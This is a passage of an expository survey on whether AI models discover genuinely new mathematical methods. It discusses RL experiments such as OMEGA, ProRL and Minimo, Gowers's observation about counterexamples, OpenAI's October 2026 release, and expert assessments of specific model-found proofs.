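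In later solutions, unlike the 2025 ones, models produced new proofs, often in a form that a computer could check. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent working in Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems without human help, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It had to write a complete formal argument each time, which requires much more than finding a reference.

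Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. They acknowledge that it can be hard to judge where a solution falls in this range, and that their benchmark cannot remove this uncertainty. Of the five AI systems they tested with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and the others solved none.

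### Answers or methods?

The best models do not solve problems mainly by recalling answers. Recall was a reasonable worry about school word problems in 2024, and it is still a good reason to distrust high scores on old public tests, especially from small models. But it can't explain how models solved the new olympiad problems of 2025 or produced most of the First Proof solutions. It is an even weaker explanation for the most famous results, because those problems had no known solution to memorise. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, after experts had tried to settle it for 80 years, and Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

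These tests don't rule out the possibility that models rely on memorised methods, and none was designed to. A known technique can solve a new problem, and the organisers of First Proof's second round observed that systems did best on problems that resembled published results. To find out whether models can do more than apply memorised methods, researchers need to test them on problems that require methods missing from their training data.

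A mathematician who recognises a reused method may still admire the result. After OpenAI's October 2026 release, the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found it, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he still called the solutions "deeply creative".

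## Can models find methods that their training did not contain?

To show that a model found a method itself, researchers have to know that its training did not supply it. This is nearly impossible with the strongest models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Most of the controlled evidence therefore comes from small models and artificial problems. In these experiments, models often solve harder versions of problems they were trained on, and under some conditions they learn to combine skills, but they have rarely adopted a different kind of method.

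### Harder cases, combined skills and unfamiliar methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, designed three tests of how far a model can go beyond what it has practised. They wrote 40 templates, in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, that a program uses to generate problems and answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 problems at a time, and tested it on problems that differed from the practice problems in one way.

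One test gives the model harder cases of a skill it has practised. For example, the model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then has to do the same for a polygon with 12 sides. The model often did well on this test. In logic puzzles about working out from clues who lives in which house, its accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on puzzles harder than any it had practised. But the gains disappeared as problems got harder still. In finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, practice at levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. At level 5, accuracy stayed at 3% even after practice at levels 1 to 4.

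In another test, the model must combine two skills it has practised separately, such as finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. It might have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Training did not improve the model's score on this combination. Scores rose by 7.5 and 15 points on the two most successful pairs of skills, but they rose little on most pairs, even when the model had become good at both skills separately.

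The last test uses problems that look familiar but need a different method. On a practice problem, for example, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can add up the cases: 40 words have three c's, 60 have two and 30 have one, which makes 130. On the test, it must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases becomes unmanageable as n grows, and it is much quicker to count all possible words and subtract those that use too many copies of a letter. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat a single letter n times break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

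Scores on problems of this kind stayed low after training, often at 0%. One type improved by 10 points, but only because the familiar method still worked on some simpler versions. On matrix-rank problems, the model's score on the test problems fell from 70% to 40% after training, while its score on the practised type rose by 56 points. Training had apparently made the model more likely to use a method that did not suit the test problems.

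The 1,000 practice problems did not include these methods, but Qwen had already trained on a huge amount of text, which probably included examples of counting everything and subtracting the exceptions. OMEGA therefore mainly tests whether a model will abandon a method it has just practised. A small model's failure in 2025 is weak evidence about whether the models of late 2026 can do this.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

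Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that a model has made. Some researchers argue that it therefore makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. To check, they compare a trained model with its base model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other, so its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. But with 100 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one, so average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to about 50%.

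In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A model can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers also read the working. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest questions in GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

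Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. But they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

The scoring system that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero helps explain why reinforcement learning gets stuck on hard problems. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and every attempt scores zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model then learns nothing from the problems for which it most needs a new method.

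Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the base models, the solutions need not have come from the training data. A base model can write an argument that nobody has written before, so it might occasionally produce a new method that reinforcement learning then makes reliable. The number of attempts also matters, because with an astronomical number, typing at random would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore kept to realistic numbers such as 128 or 1,024. If a solution appears once in a billion attempts and training makes it appear every time, the model has for practical purposes discovered it through training.

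### The reply from longer and better training

The best-known reply is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in May 2025. They argued that a model trained for much longer could solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe* that this evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the base model did badly on. They also think training on large, mixed collections of problems makes it hard to tell how a model learned a new strategy.

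These researchers, several of whom had worked on OMEGA, designed puzzles that no model could have seen. They based the puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and invented a programming language for it. In one group of puzzles, the factory has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

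Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model produced no correct solutions to reward. The researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test case that its program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of them.

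This result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model can do in a realistic number of attempts. But the training relied on partial credit, which is much harder to give in mathematics because a failed proof doesn't usually come with a score for how close it was. On a harder group of puzzles, the same approach never produced a complete solution. The puzzles also resemble designing a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may only have learned to express a known idea in an unfamiliar language.

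Sun and colleagues repeated OMEGA's three tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls. This time, after practising skills separately, the model scored 60–70% on combinations of them that it had almost never solved before. The researchers suggest that joining two pieces of a program is easier than joining two mathematical ideas. The model still scored close to zero on problems that needed a new approach, such as finding the special cases in which a ball repeats its path perfectly.

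Another way to get a model started is to show it a few solutions. Cai and colleagues chose 10 problems that a model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems, and then used reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems each time. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, some of the methods behind the improvement presumably came from the stronger model.

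### What a model needs before it can combine skills

Research mathematicians often make progress by combining known methods, so it matters whether a model can learn to do this without seeing it done. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models to apply separate functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning then enabled the models to apply two functions in a row, including pairs they had not seen combined, and to handle longer chains. Training the models to predict text from the same data did not have this effect.

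Later studies disagree about when reinforcement learning produces new combinations of skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports Yuan and colleagues, reporting that it does so if the model already has the separate skills. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models that had the skills only if they had also seen some two-part combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising single skills did little or nothing for chains of different skills, while practising chains clearly helped.

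*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. In Qu's experiment, operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. For example, F turns 52719 into 27195, and G then turns 27195 into 57195. Qu taught three small models different amounts about these operations, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning on problems that mixed F and G. The table shows their success rates on new problems before and after the reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem.

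| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Models in the second row could perform each operation almost perfectly, yet two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The exception, Gemma, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. On this account, reinforcement learning can build a new combination of operations if the model occasionally happens to produce a complete solution, but not if it never does, however well it performs each operation.

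All these experiments except Qu's operations and the invented puzzle language leave some doubt about what the model's training data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that doubt by training a model from scratch on data they had generated. The model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The training data showed only single steps.

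The researchers then set problems that were too long to solve one step at a time within the space allowed, and rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter. The model began to use shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and reused them in later problems. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 17.5% of 80 problems in 1,024 attempts each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

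Abdulsalam and colleagues checked each of the model's shortcuts against the rules and found that reinforcement learning increasingly favoured valid ones, so the model was not just skipping steps at random. When they instead trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, it picked up many invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in them. With reinforcement learning, the model avoided this because it also learned from its failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts were more common.

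This is the clearest of these cases in which a model acquired a procedure missing from its training data. Such a shortcut works much like a lemma, because it lets the model use the result of several steps without repeating them. It still combines rules the model already knew. These experiments support the view that models can learn to combine known methods, but they provide very little evidence of models inventing methods that are not combinations.

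### Systems that learn from their own proofs

A more direct approach is to give a system no human proofs to learn from. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system built around a language model whose parameters were initially random, so it had learned nothing from existing text. Given the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, Minimo proposes statements, tries to prove them, and learns from the results, aiming for statements that are difficult but that it can still prove.

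Most of Minimo's early proof attempts fail, but a failed attempt often proves something else. For example, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, Minimo may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats the attempt as a successful proof of that statement and trains on it. When the researchers turned this feature off, Minimo soon got stuck on easy statements.

Over five rounds, Minimo got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. Only its final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers n and m. The proof needs induction on m because the axioms describe only what happens when you add 1 to the second number. Induction on m means checking the case m = 0 and then showing that if the statement holds for one value of m, it holds for the next.

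Minimo's longest proofs had 11 steps. It kept no lemmas and began every proof from the axioms, so it mostly made its statements harder by making them longer. Its longest proof in group theory showed that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity, and multiplying any element by e leaves that element unchanged, so both sides equal e. People supplied the axioms, the search algorithm and a program that listed the legal moves at each point, but no proofs, so Minimo is a real, if tiny, example of a machine learning to reason from first principles.

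Poesia and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, but the axioms of arithmetic don't determine which theorems are worth proving. Without some way to judge which theorems are interesting, a system can keep proving true but useless statements forever.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, got much further by starting with far more human knowledge. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. Another model translated problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them while Lean checked its proofs. The people who wrote the original problems had therefore already decided what was interesting.

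At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three. For the most difficult problems, it generated variations of the question and trained on those before solving the original. Gowers, who helped to mark the solutions, was impressed that a program could find a non-obvious construction.

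AlphaProof found these proofs without seeing a solution, but we can't tell how many of its methods came from the human proofs and text it started with. Minimo avoids that problem, but its theorems are far too simple for us to learn much about research from them. A convincing demonstration would need a system that learned as independently as Minimo and proved theorems at least as difficult as AlphaProof's.

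### Shielding a model from the literature

Gowers's proposal from August 2026 is a compromise between these two approaches. He argues that when one of the strongest models has an idea that seems to require deep thought, we can never be sure that the model did the thinking, because it may have borrowed the idea from a similar argument in the literature. He would therefore rather test a weaker model, partly shielded from the literature, and look for what the problems it solves have in common.

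The simplest way to ensure that a model has not read about a method would be to train it only on text from before the method was published. The cap-set problem is a good candidate, because the polynomial method that solved it in 2016 surprised experts. Researchers could train a model on text from before that year and ask it to improve the best bound then known. The data for later stages of training would also have to predate 2016, since a single modern practice problem could reveal the method. If the model found the polynomial argument, it could not have recalled it from training. But text from before 2016 might not be enough to train a model that can do research, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

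Removing only the literature on one theorem would leave the model with much more mathematics to learn from, but it is difficult to do thoroughly. A successful method spreads into surveys, lecture notes, software and papers on other subjects, sometimes under another name. Removing every trace could also remove background that the original discoverers had. The researchers would also need to word the question carefully, because they know the answer and could easily hint at it. In the cap-set case, even asking for a proof that uses polynomials would reveal most of the idea.

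An invented axiom system avoids most of these problems, since it has no literature. People and models would also start with equal knowledge of it, so researchers could compare how they search. The letter-rewriting rules that Abdulsalam and colleagues used are a very simple system of this kind. But nobody would know in advance which of the system's theorems were deep, and a known technique from algebra or logic might prove the ones that look hard.

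It may be cheaper to test an existing model than to train a new one. Every model has a date after which it has seen no new text, so researchers could disconnect one from the internet and test it on theorems whose key methods appeared later. First Proof similarly used new questions to rule out remembered answers, but its organisers didn't choose them based on whether they needed a new method. Choosing suitable theorems would require experts who could judge whether each key method was really new and not just an adaptation of an older one.

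Success on such a test would be more informative than failure, because a weak model might fail for many reasons that don't apply to stronger ones. The experiments with puzzles, letters and simple axioms do not cover research mathematics, where the evidence about new methods comes mainly from experts who read the finished proofs.

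## Are models mainly good at finding counterexamples?

Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous results models had achieved by August 2026 were examples or counterexamples. In each case the model had shown that a certain kind of object exists, and often that object refuted a conjecture. Models had also proved difficult general statements, but these were mostly less impressive. If models did well only on questions that one lucky find could settle, that would support the view that they succeed by making many attempts. But only about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

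### Three results behind the pattern

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points according to formulas such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map expands or shrinks small regions near each point. For the example above, it is 1 everywhere, and the map (x, y) → (x − y², y) reverses it. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

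In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Liu (2026) describes it in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* as a map of degree 7, meaning that each term multiplies at most seven variables, counting repeats. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Leaving the extra coordinates unchanged extends the counterexample to higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

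Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and applying the map to two such points. Finding it is harder because a degree-7 map in three dimensions has up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

OpenAI's August results included the first known non-sofic group. A group is sofic if you can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table by shuffling a finite set of objects, with as few errors as you like, while still giving different elements clearly different shuffles. Before then, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

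One way to recognise a non-sofic group uses a rule about square matrices, which are grids of numbers. If a and b are square matrices of the same size and ab = 1, then ba = 1. Weighted sums of the elements of a sofic group obey the same rule, because shuffles of finitely many objects approximate the group so closely. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a construction from the October release in which ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1, so the group used in it can't be sofic.

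The multicolour Ramsey result also depends on a construction. If a colouring with k colours has no single-colour triangle, the lines of each colour form a triangle-free graph. The problem is therefore to find the largest number of points for which k triangle-free graphs can together join every pair.

One simple method is to label each point with a different string of k binary digits and let the first graph join points whose first digits differ, the second graph join points whose second digits differ, and so on. Three binary digits can't all be different, so no graph contains a triangle. This covers 2ᵏ points with k graphs, or 1,024 points with 10 graphs. Gowers mentions an improvement that uses five possible digits instead of two. Two pentagons, neither of which contains a triangle, can together join every pair of five points, so two graphs are enough for each position in the label. Ten graphs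 then cover 5⁵ = 3,125 points.

Both methods give exponential growth, and similar methods can't do better. Suppose the points of each graph can be sorted into c classes with no lines inside a class. Each point then has a list of the classes it belongs to in the k graphs. No graph joins two points with the same list, so every point must have a different list, and there can be at most cᵏ points. To beat every exponential, you need triangle-free graphs that require more and more classes. Gowers had been trying to use such graphs when he worked on the problem, so to him the model had found an example of something he weakly expected. For the many other people who had expected exponential growth, it was a counterexample.

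### Why logical form does not define a counterexample

Whether a result counts as a counterexample depends partly on what people believed beforehand. Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed all groups were sofic, so he prefers to call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic group, whereas OpenAI calls it a counterexample in its paper.

Logical form might seem to offer a firmer definition. We could say that a result is an example if it states that something exists, and a theorem if it states that something holds in every case. Gowers shows that this doesn't work by comparing two results:

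- **Vinogradov:** There is a number N such that, for every odd number n ≥ N, there are three primes that add up to n. (Gowers leaves out the word "odd", which the theorem needs.)
- **Gluskin:** There is a number c > 0 such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces at a distance of at least cn from each other.

The two statements have the same structure, but mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example.

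A normed space is a space with a way of measuring length, which you can specify by drawing the shape made up of all points at most 1 from the centre. In the plane, a disc gives ordinary length and a square gives a different kind of length. The distance between two spaces measures how much their shapes still differ after you stretch and tilt one to match the other as closely as possible. For example, a square fits between a disc that touches its sides and a disc that passes through its corners. The larger disc is √2 times as wide as the smaller one, and no stretching or tilting can reduce this ratio, so the distance is √2.

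Fritz John proved that every n-dimensional space is within √n of ordinary Euclidean space. Distances of this kind multiply, so no two spaces are more than √n × √n = n apart. But the most familiar spaces are only about √n apart. In 10,000 dimensions, then, the largest possible distance could have been anything from about 100 to 10,000. In 1981 Gluskin showed that the largest distance grows in proportion to n. He built shapes around randomly chosen points and proved that two of them would very probably be far apart.

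Gowers suggests that the two results differ in where the difficulty lies, which their formal statements don't show. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to a given n, and N was an afterthought. Gluskin could trivially find spaces with n dimensions, and all the work went into making them far apart.

Proving general theorems also involves finding things. To prove by induction that a statement holds for every whole number, you may have to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one number to the next. To prove that no continuous deformation turns a sphere into a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), you look for a property that deformation preserves and that only one of them has. A model that was good at finding objects in general should therefore do well at theorems too. Gowers concluded that models are probably not especially suited to existence statements, so he looked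 for an explanation in how they search.

### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers listed eight common ways to find an example and asked which would suit a searcher with wide knowledge and time for many attempts:

| Method | How it works | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Try standard examples | Test a claim about voting rules on majority rule, dictatorship and a few others | Knowledge and attempts |
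| Combine standard examples | Take products, quotients or limits of known objects | Gowers does not say |
| Use metavariables | Start the proof and let it show which properties the object needs | Judgement |
| Try to prove the opposite | Find a lemma that the proof would need, then look for an object that breaks it | Judgement |
| Successive approximation | Work out why a guess failed and choose the next one to avoid that fault | Judgement |
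| Build it step by step | Satisfy infinitely many easy conditions one at a time | Knowledge and attempts |
| Choose at random | Show that a random object probably works, as Gluskin did | Knowledge and attempts, unless the probabilities require a new idea |
| Choose a typical object | Show that the objects that fail make up a negligible share | Knowledge and attempts |

The Ramsey problem shows how trying to prove the opposite can help. To prove that the numbers grow only exponentially, someone could try to show that c classes are enough for every triangle-free graph. That lemma is false, and its counterexamples are the graphs to use in a construction. But a failed proof usually suggests several lemmas, and the solver has to judge which one is worth trying to disprove.

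Gowers was guessing when he divided the methods this way, and some of the October counterexamples don't fit neatly. The Next Web explained his distinction by saying that a counterexample requires "a single object, and permission to keep guessing until you have it". That fairly describes how someone might look for a map like the Jacobian one, but not the two constructions with which OpenAI's model refuted conjectures of Irving Kaplansky. According to Xie, these rely on random choices or searches, with parameters as large as e³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 130,000 digits. Nobody could write such an object down and test it, so the model had to prove that it exists.

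A counterexample can also require proving a hard general theorem. Borsuk's conjecture was that you can cut any bounded shape in n dimensions into n + 1 pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the whole. In nine dimensions that would mean 10 pieces. OpenAI's model found a nine-dimensional shape that needs at least 11. The shape can be described in one line, but the model also had to prove that no way of cutting it into 10 pieces would work. Repeated guessing might find the shape, but it would not produce that proof.

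### The October release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on roughly 9% of them. Four days after the announcement, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, published these figures:

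| Type of result | Share of the 372 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | 63% | 234 |
| Solution of a special case, according to OpenAI | 27% | 100 |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 |

The categories overlap, since a counterexample can be a full solution and have a Lean proof. About 6% of the problems posed received full solutions. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

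Leech and colleagues describe most of the results as general proofs, which they define as "proving or disproving a universal statement". But a counterexample also disproves a universal statement, so it is unclear how they separated the two. Their figure of 21% is best treated as approximate.

One result that would be hard to classify is about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. OpenAI's model proved that five colours are not enough. This is a statement about every possible colouring, but it is equivalent to the existence of a finite set of points that needs six colours. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours by constructing a set of 1,581 points. The model instead used a general argument, and Xie reports that the only finite set in its proof is the Moser spindle, a well-known arrangement of seven points.

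General theorems, like counterexamples, can overturn expectations. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on quantum bits, there is an oracle that would let a quantum computer carry it out quickly. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's model proved that there is always such an oracle. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that most people had expected the opposite.

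Gowers was talking about the most famous results, so Xie's survey of 38 groups, chosen for the prominence of their problems, tests his observation more directly than a count of all 372 groups. Going by Xie's descriptions, about eight of the 38 (21%) refute a conjecture with an example. The share in the whole release is also 21%, so counterexamples were no more common among the prominent results.

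Many of the prominent general results also had Lean proofs. Xie used Claude for the initial reading, which recorded a Lean version of the main result for 19 of the 38 groups, though in two cases it covered only part of the material. Six of the 19 are counterexamples and 13 are general results, so even among results with a Lean version, counterexamples make up less than a third. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but the statements were judged faithful in Xie's survey for 17 of the 19.

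The 13 general results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard approximation method gives is at least as hard as every problem in NP. L = BPL means that any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with very little memory and random coin flips, it can also solve with very little memory and no coin flips. Aaronson writes that L = BPL was "never in serious doubt", so the model proved something that experts already believed but had been unable to prove.

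### A lasting feature, a choice of problems or a passing stage?

The pattern held for several weeks after Gowers described it. On the day he published his post, Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude's help, announced Hadamard matrices of 12 sizes for which nobody had found one. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians expect them to exist for every size divisible by 4, so these examples supported a conjecture. Later in August, Alpöge used Claude to construct a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which Liu says answers a question from 1947. The Navier–Stokes proof in September was also an example, because it showed that a particular kind of breakdown can occur.

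By October the pattern clearly no longer held, and in November models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a general theorem at least as famous as any of their counterexamples. Models still find important examples, but this is no longer their main strength.

The choice of problems probably contributed to the earlier pattern. OpenAI chose the ten problems in its August announcement, possibly from a much larger number that it had tried. Results that are quick to confirm may also become famous first. Liu reports that the Jacobian counterexample was verified by computer within a day, while experts can need months to read a long proof. Mathematicians' habits may matter as well. Those who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, so if it is false, a counterexample that is fairly easy to find could go unnoticed for decades.

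These effects are hard to separate from improvements in the models. Between August and October, OpenAI moved from ten selected results to a release based on about 4,000 problems, and its models may have improved too. Still, the later results make it very unlikely that the pattern reflected a lasting limit on what models could prove. The best explanation is that the pattern was temporary and that the choice of problems made it more striking.

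This doesn't refute Gowers's view that models rely on broad knowledge and many attempts, because the same approach can produce general theorems. Models might still be relatively better at finding counterexamples. If 400 of the 4,000 problems had counterexamples, OpenAI's model found 19.5% of them and got results on about 8% of the other problems. But if 1,200 had counterexamples, it found only 6.5% of them and got results on 10.5% of the rest. Even with a full list of the problems, we couldn't tell which number of counterexamples is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved conjectures are false.

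## How original are the methods in proofs found by models?

Experts have to read a proof to judge how original it is, because the type of result, such as a counterexample or a general theorem, doesn't show whether the idea behind it is new. In the cases they have discussed most fully, they found that models had combined known tools in clever ways that nobody had tried on those problems. Some results since August 2026 surprised them more, though mainly because of what the models proved rather than the methods they used.

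### A thesis chapter in under two hours

In the experiment he described in May 2026, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions posed by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. One concerned the sums you get by adding every pair of numbers in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums, and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of k numbers can give any number of different sums from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that whole numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to achieve all of these counts, and asked whether smaller numbers would do.

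The model took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to prove that numbers up to a constant times k² are enough, which is the best possible apart from the constant. For k = 20, that replaces a limit of about a million with a multiple of 400. Nathanson's construction in effect used powers of 2, whose sums are all different. The model used a more efficient Sidon set, a well-known kind of set that has the same property but can contain much smaller numbers.

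Gowers then asked about adding h numbers at a time. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which numbers of sums are possible when k is large, but his sets contained numbers that grew exponentially with k. The model's first improvement took about 17 minutes, and he considered it routine. Rajagopal then asked the model, through Gowers, whether anything could replace one part of his construction and keep the numbers much smaller. He had no idea whether this was possible. The model needed about 23 minutes to find a replacement and check it, and another half hour to write it up.

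Rajagopal wanted to replace a series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64. Some of its sums coincide, as in 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and he used these coincidences to control how many different sums the whole set had. The model instead chose numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on with no short coincidences among themselves, and combined them in a set with 0 and 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃ and so on. Each u then gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0. With 21 numbers, the original series has 19 coincidences of this kind and the model's set has 10, which is enough for the proof. For a fixed h, the model's numbers grow only like a fixed power of k.

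Most of the model's proof closely follows Rajagopal's earlier one. The new idea was to imitate a geometric series using numbers without short coincidences, which mathematicians have known how to find for decades. Rajagopal called the idea "original and clever", and said he would have been very proud to think of it after a week or two. As far as he could tell, nobody had done this before.

Gowers judged the result to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", but not amazing, because it depended so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. Gowers contributed no mathematics himself, but Rajagopal's question specified which part of the construction to replace. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model could solve a well-chosen problem than that it could choose one.

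### Points one unit apart

Later that month, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without any such guidance. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edges has 4 other points at distance 1, but 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If you shrink the grid by a factor of √65, those 16 points end up at distance 1.

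The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes are one more than a multiple of 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be bigger. Erdős showed that with the best choice, the number of unit distances grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, no arrangement has more than n^(1+ε) unit distances when n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this bound for some fixed ε.

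In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians, including Gowers. They explain that we can treat each point in the grid as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Number theorists study many larger systems like this one. Each has a degree, which is 2 for the grid and higher for more complicated systems.

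The most natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose another system and use larger and larger numbers from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, points out that this only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system you choose. So someone who tried it would see no reason to look at more complicated systems. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and let the degree of the system grow without limit.

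The proof needed an infinite sequence of number systems whose numbers do not become too thinly spread as the degree grows. Golod and Shafarevich showed how to construct such sequences in the 1960s. The step that produces many unit distances resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Others had already used these sequences to design codes and pack spheres, but those problems naturally involve many dimensions. Using them for points in a plane was much less common.

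A formal version of the proof also shows how much it relies on earlier work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes translating the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes only two earlier published results without proof, one by Golod and Shafarevich and the other by Shafarevich.

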